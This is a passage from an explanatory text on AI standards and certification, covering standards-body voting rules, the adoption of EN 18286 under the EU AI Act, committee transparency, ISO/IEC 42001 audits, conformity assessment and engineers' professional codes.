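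At the enquiry stage, national bodies consult people in their own countries, then vote and comment on the draft. A final yes-or-no vote usually follows, though ISO can skip it if the draft passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes. After publication, the committee reviews the standard at least every five years and decides whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

ITS Standards' *How we work* describes a similar process for European standards. A working group agrees on a draft, CEN members vote and comment on it in an enquiry, and a formal vote follows. The main difference comes after publication. SBS's *How are standards drafted* explains that every CEN member country must adopt a European standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Countries don't have to do either for an ISO standard.

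### How many votes it takes

The voting rules of the main bodies differ enough that the same result can pass in one and fail in another:

| Body | Who votes | What approval requires | 21 for, 9 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National bodies, with one vote each | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | Fails |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies, with more votes for larger countries | 71% of the weighted votes in favour | Depends on which countries |
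| IEEE | Individuals, or organisations in some projects | 75% of the group returns a ballot, and 75% of the yes and no votes are in favour | Fails |

The first row follows ISO's own account of its enquiry vote. The 71% in the second comes from Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)*.

Suppose 30 countries, all P-members, vote on an ISO draft, with 21 for and 9 against. The share in favour is 21/30, or 70%, which meets the two-thirds requirement. But the share against is 9/30, or 30%, which exceeds the limit of one quarter, so the draft goes back to the committee. Abstentions don't count, so if the committee rewrites a clause and two of the nine opponents then abstain, the share against falls to 7/28, exactly one quarter, and the draft passes.

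When only P-members vote, the two-thirds test adds nothing, because the other test already requires three-quarters in favour. It matters when other countries vote too, because it stops countries that took no part in the work from outvoting those that did. If 12 of 20 P-members support a draft and 15 other countries all vote yes, only 8 of 35 votes, or 23%, are against. The draft fails anyway, because only 60% of the P-members support it.

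Some results are very close. In 2010, ISO's draft guidance on social responsibility passed its enquiry with 60 votes for and 18 against, and would have failed if two of the supporters had voted against it.

A draft that fails can still pass soon afterwards. In September 2007 a standard for Microsoft's office document format failed both tests, with 53% of P-members in favour and 26% of all votes against. The national bodies met to deal with the comments and had 30 days to change their votes. According to Quality Digest, support among P-members rose to 75% and the share of all votes against fell to 14%, so the draft passed. The case also showed how a company can influence a national vote. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partner companies incentives to join the Swedish committee and vote yes. Sweden's standards body annulled its vote, officially because one participant had voted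 more than once.

Under an EU law from 2022, only the national standards bodies of the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) can make decisions on European standards that the Commission has requested. Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye belong to CEN and can help to draft the AI standards, but their national bodies cannot take part in these decisions. CEN and CENELEC have applied this rule since July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023), and CEN's *Voting policy* sets separate approval criteria for requested standards.

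### How EN 18286 became the first AI Act standard

The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the standards to cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. EN 18286 covers quality management, which is how a company organises itself to meet its legal duties.

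The standards were due by August 2025, but none was ready. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, blames the amount of work, the difficulty of reaching agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements for which no established practice existed. Standards can be delayed even in industries that engineers understand far better than AI. European cement makers, for example, have waited more than a decade for a revision of one of their standards.

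Adopting an existing international standard would have saved time, and ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, was the obvious candidate. But like ISO/IEC 23894, it deals with risks to the organisation, and the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives this as a reason for rejecting it.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the European drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the documents and how the documents fitted together, as the European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

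In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC called exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the two bodies would skip the formal vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard.

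Some committee members objected to the new procedure. Consensus normally comes from experts arguing over a text while they can still change it, and members who see a nearly finished draft have less influence. The delay in handling comments is another drawback. If a consumer group finds an ambiguous clause during the enquiry, the committee could normally correct it before the final vote, but under the shorter procedure companies might have to follow the ambiguous text for years. The two bodies replied that the enquiry remained open to everyone and that they had to balance speed with consensus. Their case was reasonable, since the high-risk rules were then due to apply in August 2026.

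EN 18286 went to public enquiry in the autumn of 2025, and CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). They probably did so without a separate formal vote, since the October decision allowed them to skip it and the announcement of the approval doesn't mention one. A catalogue record for the standard lists a stage called "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval", which opened and closed on 11 June. A formal vote normally lasts about two months, so these dates fit a skipped vote, but the record may show only the day on which a longer vote closed. National bodies had already voted once, during the enquiry.

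The Commission then checked the standard against the Act. On 14 October 2026 it cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal through an implementing decision, which Digital Policy Alert identifies as number 2026/2274. The whole process took almost three years and five months.

### What the citation changes

Since that date, a company that follows EN 18286 has had a presumption of conformity with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The Commission's FAQ describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. An authority that thinks the company's quality management is inadequate has to prove it. A company that uses another method has to explain why that method complies with the law.

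The presumption covers only the legal requirements that an annex to the standard links to particular clauses. For example, the maker of a hiring tool could follow EN 18286 fully and gain no presumption that the tool's data or accuracy meet the Act's requirements, because other standards cover those subjects. An authority can also show that a company did not follow the standard, or that its system breaks the law anyway. Complying with the AI Act is not a defence against a claim under discrimination law.

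The standard can also lose its status. A member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Companies don't have to follow harmonised standards, but in practice they may have little choice. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, points out in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that a standard can be the only practical way to demonstrate compliance. Smith gives the example of radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by an outside body, instead of assessing their own products, until the EU cited standards for certain cybersecurity requirements in 2025.

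Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own rules, called common specifications, if, for example, the standards are late or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as the standards, and a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any. It preferred to issue guidance while it waited for the standards, and would reconsider if they proved inadequate. Writing common specifications would have required technical expertise and time, but the decision also left CEN and CENELEC with little competition.

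### Late standards and the postponed rules

The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking these dates to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported.

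Linking the rules to the standards in this way would have given companies a reason to work slowly, because those that would have to obey the rules also help to write the standards. The final law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, instead postponed the rules to fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

Late standards were one official reason for the delay. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It gives equal weight to member states' slowness in setting up authorities and arrangements for checking systems. Both were real obstacles, but neither made a delay inevitable. The Act allows companies to comply without harmonised standards, and the Commission could have written common specifications. Lawmakers also wanted to reduce the burden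 on businesses in general, and the same law relaxed several duties unrelated to standards.

Companies can already use EN 18286 to gain a presumption that they meet a duty which, because of the postponement, will not bind them until December 2027. The delay gives them time to prepare and gives the committee time to finish the other standards.

### The American route

The United States has no equivalent of the Official Journal citation for AI standards. A 1995 law tells federal agencies to use standards written by private bodies where practical, and NIST supports those bodies without controlling them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework took about 18 months from the first public request for information to publication in January 2023. That is less than half the time EN 18286 took, but the task was easier because the framework contains no requirements that an organization could fail in an assessment.

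In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up the early stages of standards work. Its staff collect ideas from the public, write a preliminary text called a "zero draft" and offer it to a standards body, whose members can change or reject it. The first subjects were the documentation of datasets and models, and the testing of AI systems. A committee that begins with a complete text can save months, though the people who write the first draft also influence which questions the committee discusses.

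NIST has since turned to AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as booking travel or changing software with little supervision. Early in 2026 it asked the public how to secure such systems, launched an initiative on agent standards, and published a concept paper on how an organisation can identify an agent and control what it may do. If an employee's agent orders equipment from a supplier, for example, the supplier needs to know whose agent it is and how much it may spend, and both companies need a record in case something goes wrong. Common technical rules would help even without a law, because agents from different companies have to work together.

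American standards can still gain legal weight in other ways. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Courts can also use a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A company knows less in advance about its legal position than it would in Europe, but it does not have to wait for a committee to finish writing a standard.

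### Who sits on the committee

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants in JTC 21, the European AI committee. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from universities, and 9%, or about 13 people, from civil society, which represents groups such as consumers and workers.

In January 2025 the Commission replied that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. It accepted that industry was still in the majority and argued that technical documents need industry's knowledge. A year later it told the Ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire from March 2025, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities and universities.

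These figures may conflict less than they seem to. The campaign group grouped consultants with companies, but some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. People who care about diversity may also have been more likely to answer it. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The Commission doesn't have this information either.

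Counting people also gives an incomplete picture of influence, because national bodies cast the votes and experts who can attend every meeting do much of the drafting. A large company can pay an engineer to work on standards full time. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU for its work on all standards, from toys to AI. ETUC, which represents trade unions, receives about €366,000.

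Some smaller interests nevertheless have important positions. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a group on making the committee more inclusive, and ANEC has experts in every working group. These roles give them a say in how the committee works, but not necessarily the time or technical staff to examine every clause.

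Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, meeting minutes and working documents, and to require consultants to name their clients. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who the other participants are or whom they work for, unless those others agree or the official minutes include the information.

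The Commission argued against applying the rules for its own expert groups because those experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but a weak reason for secrecy, since a committee could let a Microsoft engineer take part and still disclose the engineer's employer.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, and her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve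 civil society more. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to push the standards bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions. These suggestions don't bind the Commission. It has no direct control over the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC, but it funds part of their work and decides which standards to cite.

### Should a technical committee settle questions of rights?

Critics argue that a private committee should not decide how far a machine may interfere with people's rights. Voters can remove lawmakers who get such a question wrong, but they mostly don't know who sits on a standards committee. When Anjinho opened her inquiry, she accepted that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

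A 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice strengthened this argument. In a case about defective stone in a Dublin youth centre, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work closely. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what these bodies produced or how they produced it. After Anjinho questioned this, it acknowledged that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting.

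Defenders of the system reply that the committee works within limits set by elected lawmakers. The Commission checks each standard before citing it, and member states and the Parliament can object afterwards. Anyone may comment during the enquiry, and companies may choose another way to comply. Defenders can also point out that someone has to turn the law into practical instructions. Without standards, each company or its consultants would do this alone, with less discussion and no public comment.

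The Commission's reviewers assess standards against criteria that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under these criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. The criteria suit a limit on braking force, but they are difficult for the committee to meet when the subject is fairness. Setting a maximum gap in error rates is a political decision, while leaving the figure to the provider, as the drafts on bias and risk management mostly do, permits the kind of choice that the criteria are meant to exclude.

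It would be better if the committee defined how to measure the gap and the Commission set limits for the most serious uses, after a public debate. Common specifications would give the Commission a legal way to set them. The limits would still be controversial, but people would know who had chosen them and whom to ask to change them.

### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies fund part of their work by selling their documents. ISO/IEC 42001 costs about 200 Swiss francs, which is a small expense for a large company. But a start-up may need ten or more standards, and many of them refer to others that it must also buy. The draft of EN 18286, however, lists no other document as essential for applying it. Even one standard is expensive for a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the maker of a hiring tool had to do.

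Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the texts were under copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access, since harmonised standards form part of EU law and people must be able to find out what the law requires.

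The ruling obliges the Commission to disclose the standards on request, but it does not require standards bodies to put everything online for free. The Commission reads it narrowly, holding that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that reading, EN 18286 came within the ruling in October 2026, but the drafts on bias and risk management are not yet covered. Minutes and experts' contributions would remain confidential even after citation. Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to minutes and lists of participants.

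People can see drafts earlier by commenting through their national standards body during the enquiry or by joining its committee, though some bodies charge for membership. Either way, they need to know the draft exists and have time to study it.

Free access would require another source of money. Taxpayers fund NIST, which publishes its frameworks at no charge, and IEEE offers IEEE 7000 free through a programme for its AI ethics standards. The EU already gives CEN and CENELEC grants for work on the AI Act. It could also pay them to publish the cited standards for free, although ISO and IEC would expect compensation for European standards that reproduce their text. In late 2024, ISO and IEC challenged the Commission's release of such standards in court.

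## Certifying organisations and products

A company can buy a standard without following it, so buyers and regulators often want someone to check whether it complies. The resulting certificate may cover an organisation's management system or one of its products, and the two kinds of certificate support very different conclusions.

Suppose an employer is choosing between two hiring tools. One maker has a certificate for its AI management system. The employer can infer that somebody there is responsible for AI risks, staff record their decisions and the company has a complaints procedure, but learns nothing about the tool's error rates. The other maker has a certificate for version 3.1 of its tool. That version met the stated criteria when an assessor examined it, but the employer doesn't know whether a later version, such as 3.4, still does, or how the maker would handle a complaint.

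Confusing certification of an organisation with certification of its products can be dangerous. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland regularly audited the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. The company was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and staff hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice later ruled that certifiers had no duty to test the implants or visit unannounced unless they had evidence of a problem.

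### Who checks the certifiers

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and COFRAC in France, check that certifiers are competent and impartial. They review a certifier's files, watch its auditors at work and can withdraw its accreditation. Certifiers of management systems have to meet the international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1, and certifiers of products have to meet ISO/IEC 17065. Accreditation bodies also assess each other, so a certificate from one country is usually accepted in others. Unaccredited firms can sell certificates too, so buyers should check that a certificate names an accreditation body.

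Notified bodies, which assess products under EU law, need a designation from their government. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act require a body to state which products and technologies it wants to assess. Separate codes cover machine learning on structured data, machine learning on images, and emerging technologies, including AI agents. This should prevent a body with expertise only in structured data from assessing face recognition.

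### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main standard for AI management systems. An organisation decides which of its AI activities the system covers, and its leaders adopt an AI policy. Staff assess the risks and the possible effects on individuals and society, then choose controls. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and giving people a way to report problems. The organisation states which controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others. Staff also run internal audits and correct what goes wrong.

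Under the standard, the maker of a hiring tool sets its own criteria, and the auditor checks whether they exist and whether staff follow them. The standard does not set a maximum error rate for the tool.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for certifiers, including what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the length of an audit. In the first stage of an audit, auditors read the organisation's documents and decide whether it is ready for the second. In the second stage, they interview staff, sample records and check whether people do what the documents describe. The organisation must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one it needs only a plan to correct it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. A certifier may not certify a system that it recently helped to design.

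Several large AI developers hold the certificate. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024, Google Cloud soon afterwards, and Anthropic in January 2025. Microsoft obtained one for its 365 Copilot assistant the same year. The scope of a certificate also matters. Amazon's first covered only four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, and two that extract text from documents and speech, so customers of its other AI services could conclude very little from it.

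### What a sample of records can miss

Auditors can't read everything. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool has 500 records of changes to its software, and 25 of them, or 5%, lack the required test result. An auditor draws 25 records at random. The chance that the first is in order is 475/500, the chance that the second is too is 474/499, and so on:

(475/500) × (474/499) × … × (451/476) ≈ 0.27

The auditor therefore has a 27% chance of finding nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record, the auditor would need to draw 56. Even if all 25 records drawn are sound, about 55 in the whole set, or 11%, could still be faulty.

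Repeated audits help to catch common faults. If the fault rate stays at 5% and an auditor draws a fresh random sample of 25 records each year, the chance of missing it three times in a row is about 2%. Repeated audits help much less with a rare but serious fault. If an engineer falsified a single test result, one audit has only a 5% chance of selecting that record. Auditors often use their judgment instead of drawing at random, which can be better if they concentrate on the week before a release, but is much worse if the company chooses the records for them.

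### What EN 18286 asks for

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, also describes a management system, but has a narrower aim. In the public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), quality means meeting the regulatory requirements. The draft contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, where quality also includes meeting customers' expectations. If recruiters find a hiring tool slow and ugly, for example, that is not a quality problem in the draft's sense.

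The system covers a defined set of AI products and follows each of them from the first idea until it goes out of use. The main clauses are:

| Clause of the draft | What the provider must do | Invented example for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | List the legal requirements and the AI systems covered, and plan how to comply | Decide how to show that the tool meets the Act's accuracy rules |
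| 5. Management responsibility | Set a policy and assign responsibilities, including one role that oversees risk management | The head of safety approves each safeguard |
| 6 and 7. Planning and support | Set verifiable objectives and provide enough skilled staff | Someone on the team understands discrimination law |
| 8. Product realization | Define the purpose, write requirements, manage the data, and test against limits | The limit of 5 percentage points is in the test plan |
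| 9. Operation and control | Track versions, suppliers, changes, problems in use and serious incidents | Each rejection can be traced to a software version |
| 10. Performance evaluation | Review whether the management system works | A serious incident that exposes a weakness leads to an extra review |

Under clause 4, a provider that relies on anything other than harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications must supply objective evidence that its methods meet the law.

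Under Clause 8 of the draft, requirements for an AI system must be complete, unambiguous, possible to verify or validate, and consistent with each other. A maker that demanded both equal error rates and equally reliable recommendations for two groups of applicants would usually break the consistency rule, so it would have to choose between them before testing. The draft recommends, but does not require, asking the people a system could affect about their fundamental rights.

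The deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days, much as in the code of practice for general-purpose models. These incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that illegally discriminates could trigger a report even if nobody is physically hurt.

The final standard seems to have kept this structure. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* lists most of the same subjects, including suppliers, incident reports and consultation on fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC did change the stated scope, dropping the word "improvement" and adding that the standard is mainly for organisations that provide high-risk systems.

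### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough for the AI Act

The EU has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in its Official Journal, so following the standard gives no presumption of conformity. A company could still try to argue that it conforms, but the standard's focus on risks to the organisation would weaken its case.

Another problem is the freedom to choose controls. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that a harmonised standard must not leave such choices to the provider. A maker could also have an excellent system for assessing risks and still sell a hiring tool that fails the Act's accuracy requirement, because the auditor examined how the maker manages AI, not whether the tool complies.

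A table in the European draft matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company can still reuse much of its paperwork on training, document control and internal reviews. The table lists no counterpart for the draft's clause on a strategy for complying with the law, so the company would have to write that part from scratch.

A certificate for EN 18286 itself would add no legal presumption either, since that comes from following the standard, with or without a certificate.

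### When a provider may assess itself

Most providers of high-risk AI systems will not need an outside body. The route depends on the kind of system:

| System | Who assesses it before sale or first use |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed high-risk uses | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition or emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
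| AI safety component in a product such as a lift, toy or medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires |
| Driverless shuttles and machinery | Whoever vehicle or machinery law requires, mostly outside the AI Act's own procedures |

The second paragraph of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a copy of the legal text, requires providers of hiring tools and similar systems to assess them through internal control, without a notified body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and uses the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product match that documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity.

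Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and there may be too few qualified assessors to examine every hiring tool in Europe. But the company that sets the limit for unfairness also runs the test and decides whether the tool passes. Authorities can inspect the documents later and impose fines, though they first need a reason to inspect that company.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider of a high-risk biometric system can choose internal control only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications. If the standards on accuracy, data quality and other subjects are still missing when the rules start to apply in December 2027, every such provider will need an outside assessment. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisory authority carries out the assessment instead of a notified body.

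The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes how a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation, and continues to monitor the quality management system after approving it. The body can also get access to the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. These powers make the assessment considerably more demanding than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

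In 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act to clarify that adding a high-risk AI component to a product does not automatically require assessment by a notified body. A toy maker that may assess its own toys under toy law can still do so, but only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. The amendments also moved machinery out of the Act's ordinary procedures. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

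### Voluntary marks for AI products

Providers can also pay for a voluntary assessment such as IEEE CertifAIEd, which covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor studies the product and its setting, selects the criteria that apply, and examines the provider's evidence. A certifier then decides whether to award the certification mark. IEEE also certifies individual assessors under the same name.

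The testing company TÜV Austria takes a more statistical approach in its Trusted AI scheme, which it developed with researchers in Linz. It assesses individual machine learning applications for security, data protection, ethics and performance. The developer has to define precisely where the application will be used, set a minimum performance level, and then test the application on a random sample from that setting. For example, daytime tests of a pedestrian detector would not count as evidence of how well it works at dusk.

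Neither mark gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Trusted AI approach gives buyers firmer evidence of how well a product works, because it requires a measured result under stated conditions. CertifAIEd covers issues that a performance test can't measure, such as whether anyone is accountable for a wrong decision.

### Approving updates in advance

A product certificate can become outdated with the next software update. For medical devices, a 2022 US law partly solves this by letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

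The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects bleeding on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from two new scanners. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 92% of bleeds in 1,000 scans that the developers have never used. If it found only 90%, the old version would stay in service. The maker would have to return to the FDA to extend the software to children, which the plan does not mention.

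CEN-CENELEC included much the same three parts in the draft of EN 18286. Under the AI Act, changes that a provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. The draft suggests assessing the cumulative effect of all planned changes. If each update may be up to half a percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate by 5 points without breaking the rule. The maker should compare every version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

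Approving a plan in advance works best for narrow products with a clear measure of success. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because a new version may gain abilities that nobody planned.

### Does certification change outcomes?

No published study appears to have measured whether certification makes AI systems safer or fairer. The best evidence comes from older management system standards and is moderately encouraging.

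| Standard | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 (quality) | Levine and Toffel (2010) compared certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 | Sales and employment grew by roughly a tenth more; certified companies were more likely to report no injuries, but injury costs did not clearly change |
| ISO 14001 (environment) | Barla (2007) followed 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec month by month | One measure of water pollution fell by about 9%; two others did not improve |
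| OHSAS 18001 (workplace safety, replaced by ISO 45001) | Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) compared certified US workplaces with similar uncertified ones | About 20% fewer injuries and illnesses after certification |

The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to get certified. The workplace safety study found that workplaces that obtained a certificate had fewer injuries even before certification, so part of the difference between certified and uncertified companies comes from which ones apply. Matching similar companies reduces this problem but can't remove it, since a new manager who cares about safety might both seek a certificate and prevent accidents in other ways.

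It is also uncertain whether these effects would carry over to AI. The maker of a hiring tool usually doesn't know which suitable applicants the tool rejected, whereas a factory manager knows when someone breaks an arm, so the toolmaker has less information to use in its procedures. Researchers could still test for the effects by measuring the error rates of similar tools before and after some of their makers obtained a certificate.

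The evidence on how to pay auditors is stronger. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported a two-year experiment in which they randomly assigned some factories to a new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

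Providers usually choose and pay their notified bodies, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. The 2026 amendments make an exception for high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and that need an outside assessment. The EU's AI Office is responsible for these assessments, and the Commission, rather than the provider, assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly.

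### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. It has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the employees know the design best. This arrangement coincided with decades of improving airline safety, but it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software used only one of the two sensors at a time. Late in the design, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Important FAA officials did not know how powerful it had become. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

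A congressional investigation found that Boeing had received a warning in 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond after the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees in this role, 39% reported feeling undue pressure.

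The assessors' findings could delay their own employer's schedule, the regulator lost track of a change to the product, and an assumption about human behaviour stayed in the analysis after a test had contradicted it. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' representatives individually and made it illegal to interfere with their work.

### How to read a certificate

The buyer of an AI product should first check what the certificate covers. It may cover one office, four services out of forty, or a version that the maker no longer sells. For ISO/IEC 42001, the buyer can also ask which controls the company left out. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, should have a very good reason for excluding the controls on data quality.

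The buyer should then find out who chose and paid the assessor, and whether the assessor also sells advice to the company. The company normally pays, and this doesn't prove that the result is wrong. It is more worrying if the company changed certifiers shortly after a bad audit, or if the accreditation body has never examined the certifier's work on AI.

The most serious warning sign for a product is an assessment based on paperwork without tests. The buyer can ask for one result that the assessor measured or repeated, along with the sample size, test conditions and software version. If the assessor only confirmed that the company has a testing procedure, the buyer still needs evidence that the product works.

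## Codes of ethics, licences and the duties of the individual engineer

A manager at a certified company can still ask an engineer to release a product that the engineer thinks is dangerous. Professional codes require engineers to put the public first, and in some fields a state board can take away the licence of an engineer who doesn't. Most people who build AI systems aren't licensed, so what they do depends more on their own judgment, whistleblowing law and whether their colleagues support them.

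### What the three codes require

The ACM (2018), IEEE and NSPE (2021) codes all put the public first, but they differ on what someone should do after their warning has failed.

| Duty | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Treat the public good as the paramount consideration | Hold public safety, health and welfare paramount | The same as IEEE |
| Competence | Tell the employer or client about any missing expertise | Take on work only if qualified, or after disclosing relevant limitations | Take on work only if qualified by education or experience |
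| Danger | Report signs of risk; if leaders don't act, whistleblowing may be necessary | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public | If overruled when life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority |
| Work done with AI tools | No specific rule, but general duties of quality and honesty | No specific rule, but a duty to correct errors and make realistic claims | No specific rule, but engineers may sign only work done under their direction and control |

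Suppose an engineer finds that the shuttle's detector often misses wheelchair users, and a manager decides to launch anyway. NSPE gives the clearest instruction: the engineer must notify the company and, where appropriate, an outside authority such as the road safety regulator. IEEE requires prompt disclosure but doesn't specify to whom. ACM tells its members to assess the situation carefully before reporting, because a misguided report can do harm. This is reasonable, but a nervous engineer could use it as an excuse to wait.

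Only ACM has a rule about machine learning. Under this rule, developers should take "extraordinary care", and if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess those risks frequently or not deploy the system. Taken literally, the second requirement applies to every frontier model.

### Who has to follow them

Every IEEE member agrees to its code of ethics on joining, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. ACM's code binds its members, including those of its special interest groups. Programmers who belong to neither society have not agreed to either code, and software companies rarely require membership.

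Under ACM's enforcement procedure, a complaint must normally arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. That is short for a hiring tool, because it may take years to discover that the tool rejected suitable people. Sanctions range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. If the case goes to ACM's full council, three-quarters of all council members must vote for the sanction. IEEE (2022) can also censure, suspend or expel a member, but neither society can stop anyone from working as a programmer.

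ACM keeps its disciplinary proceedings largely confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often it has punished anyone for dangerous work. *Communications of the ACM* notes that some people want the society to disclose more of its findings. IEEE announces some sanctions. Its *Notice to Membership* (2023) reports a member's five-year suspension, though for breaking the rule against harassment rather than the one on public safety.

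NSPE's code has more force in practice because many of the engineers who follow it are licensed. State licensing laws contain ethical rules of their own, and a state board can suspend or revoke a licence.

### An ethics ruling on AI-assisted design

NSPE has a board of seven licensed engineers that publishes opinions on ethical cases. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* points out that the opinions aren't legal advice, but they show how experienced engineers interpret the code. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the board considered the case of "Engineer A", an environmental engineer whose client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changing the site's infrastructure.

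Engineer A's mentor, who used to review the drafts, had retired. Engineer A therefore used AI to write a first draft of the report, checked the key facts against journal articles and searched for copied phrases. Engineer A produced the plans with an unfamiliar AI drafting tool and gave them only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

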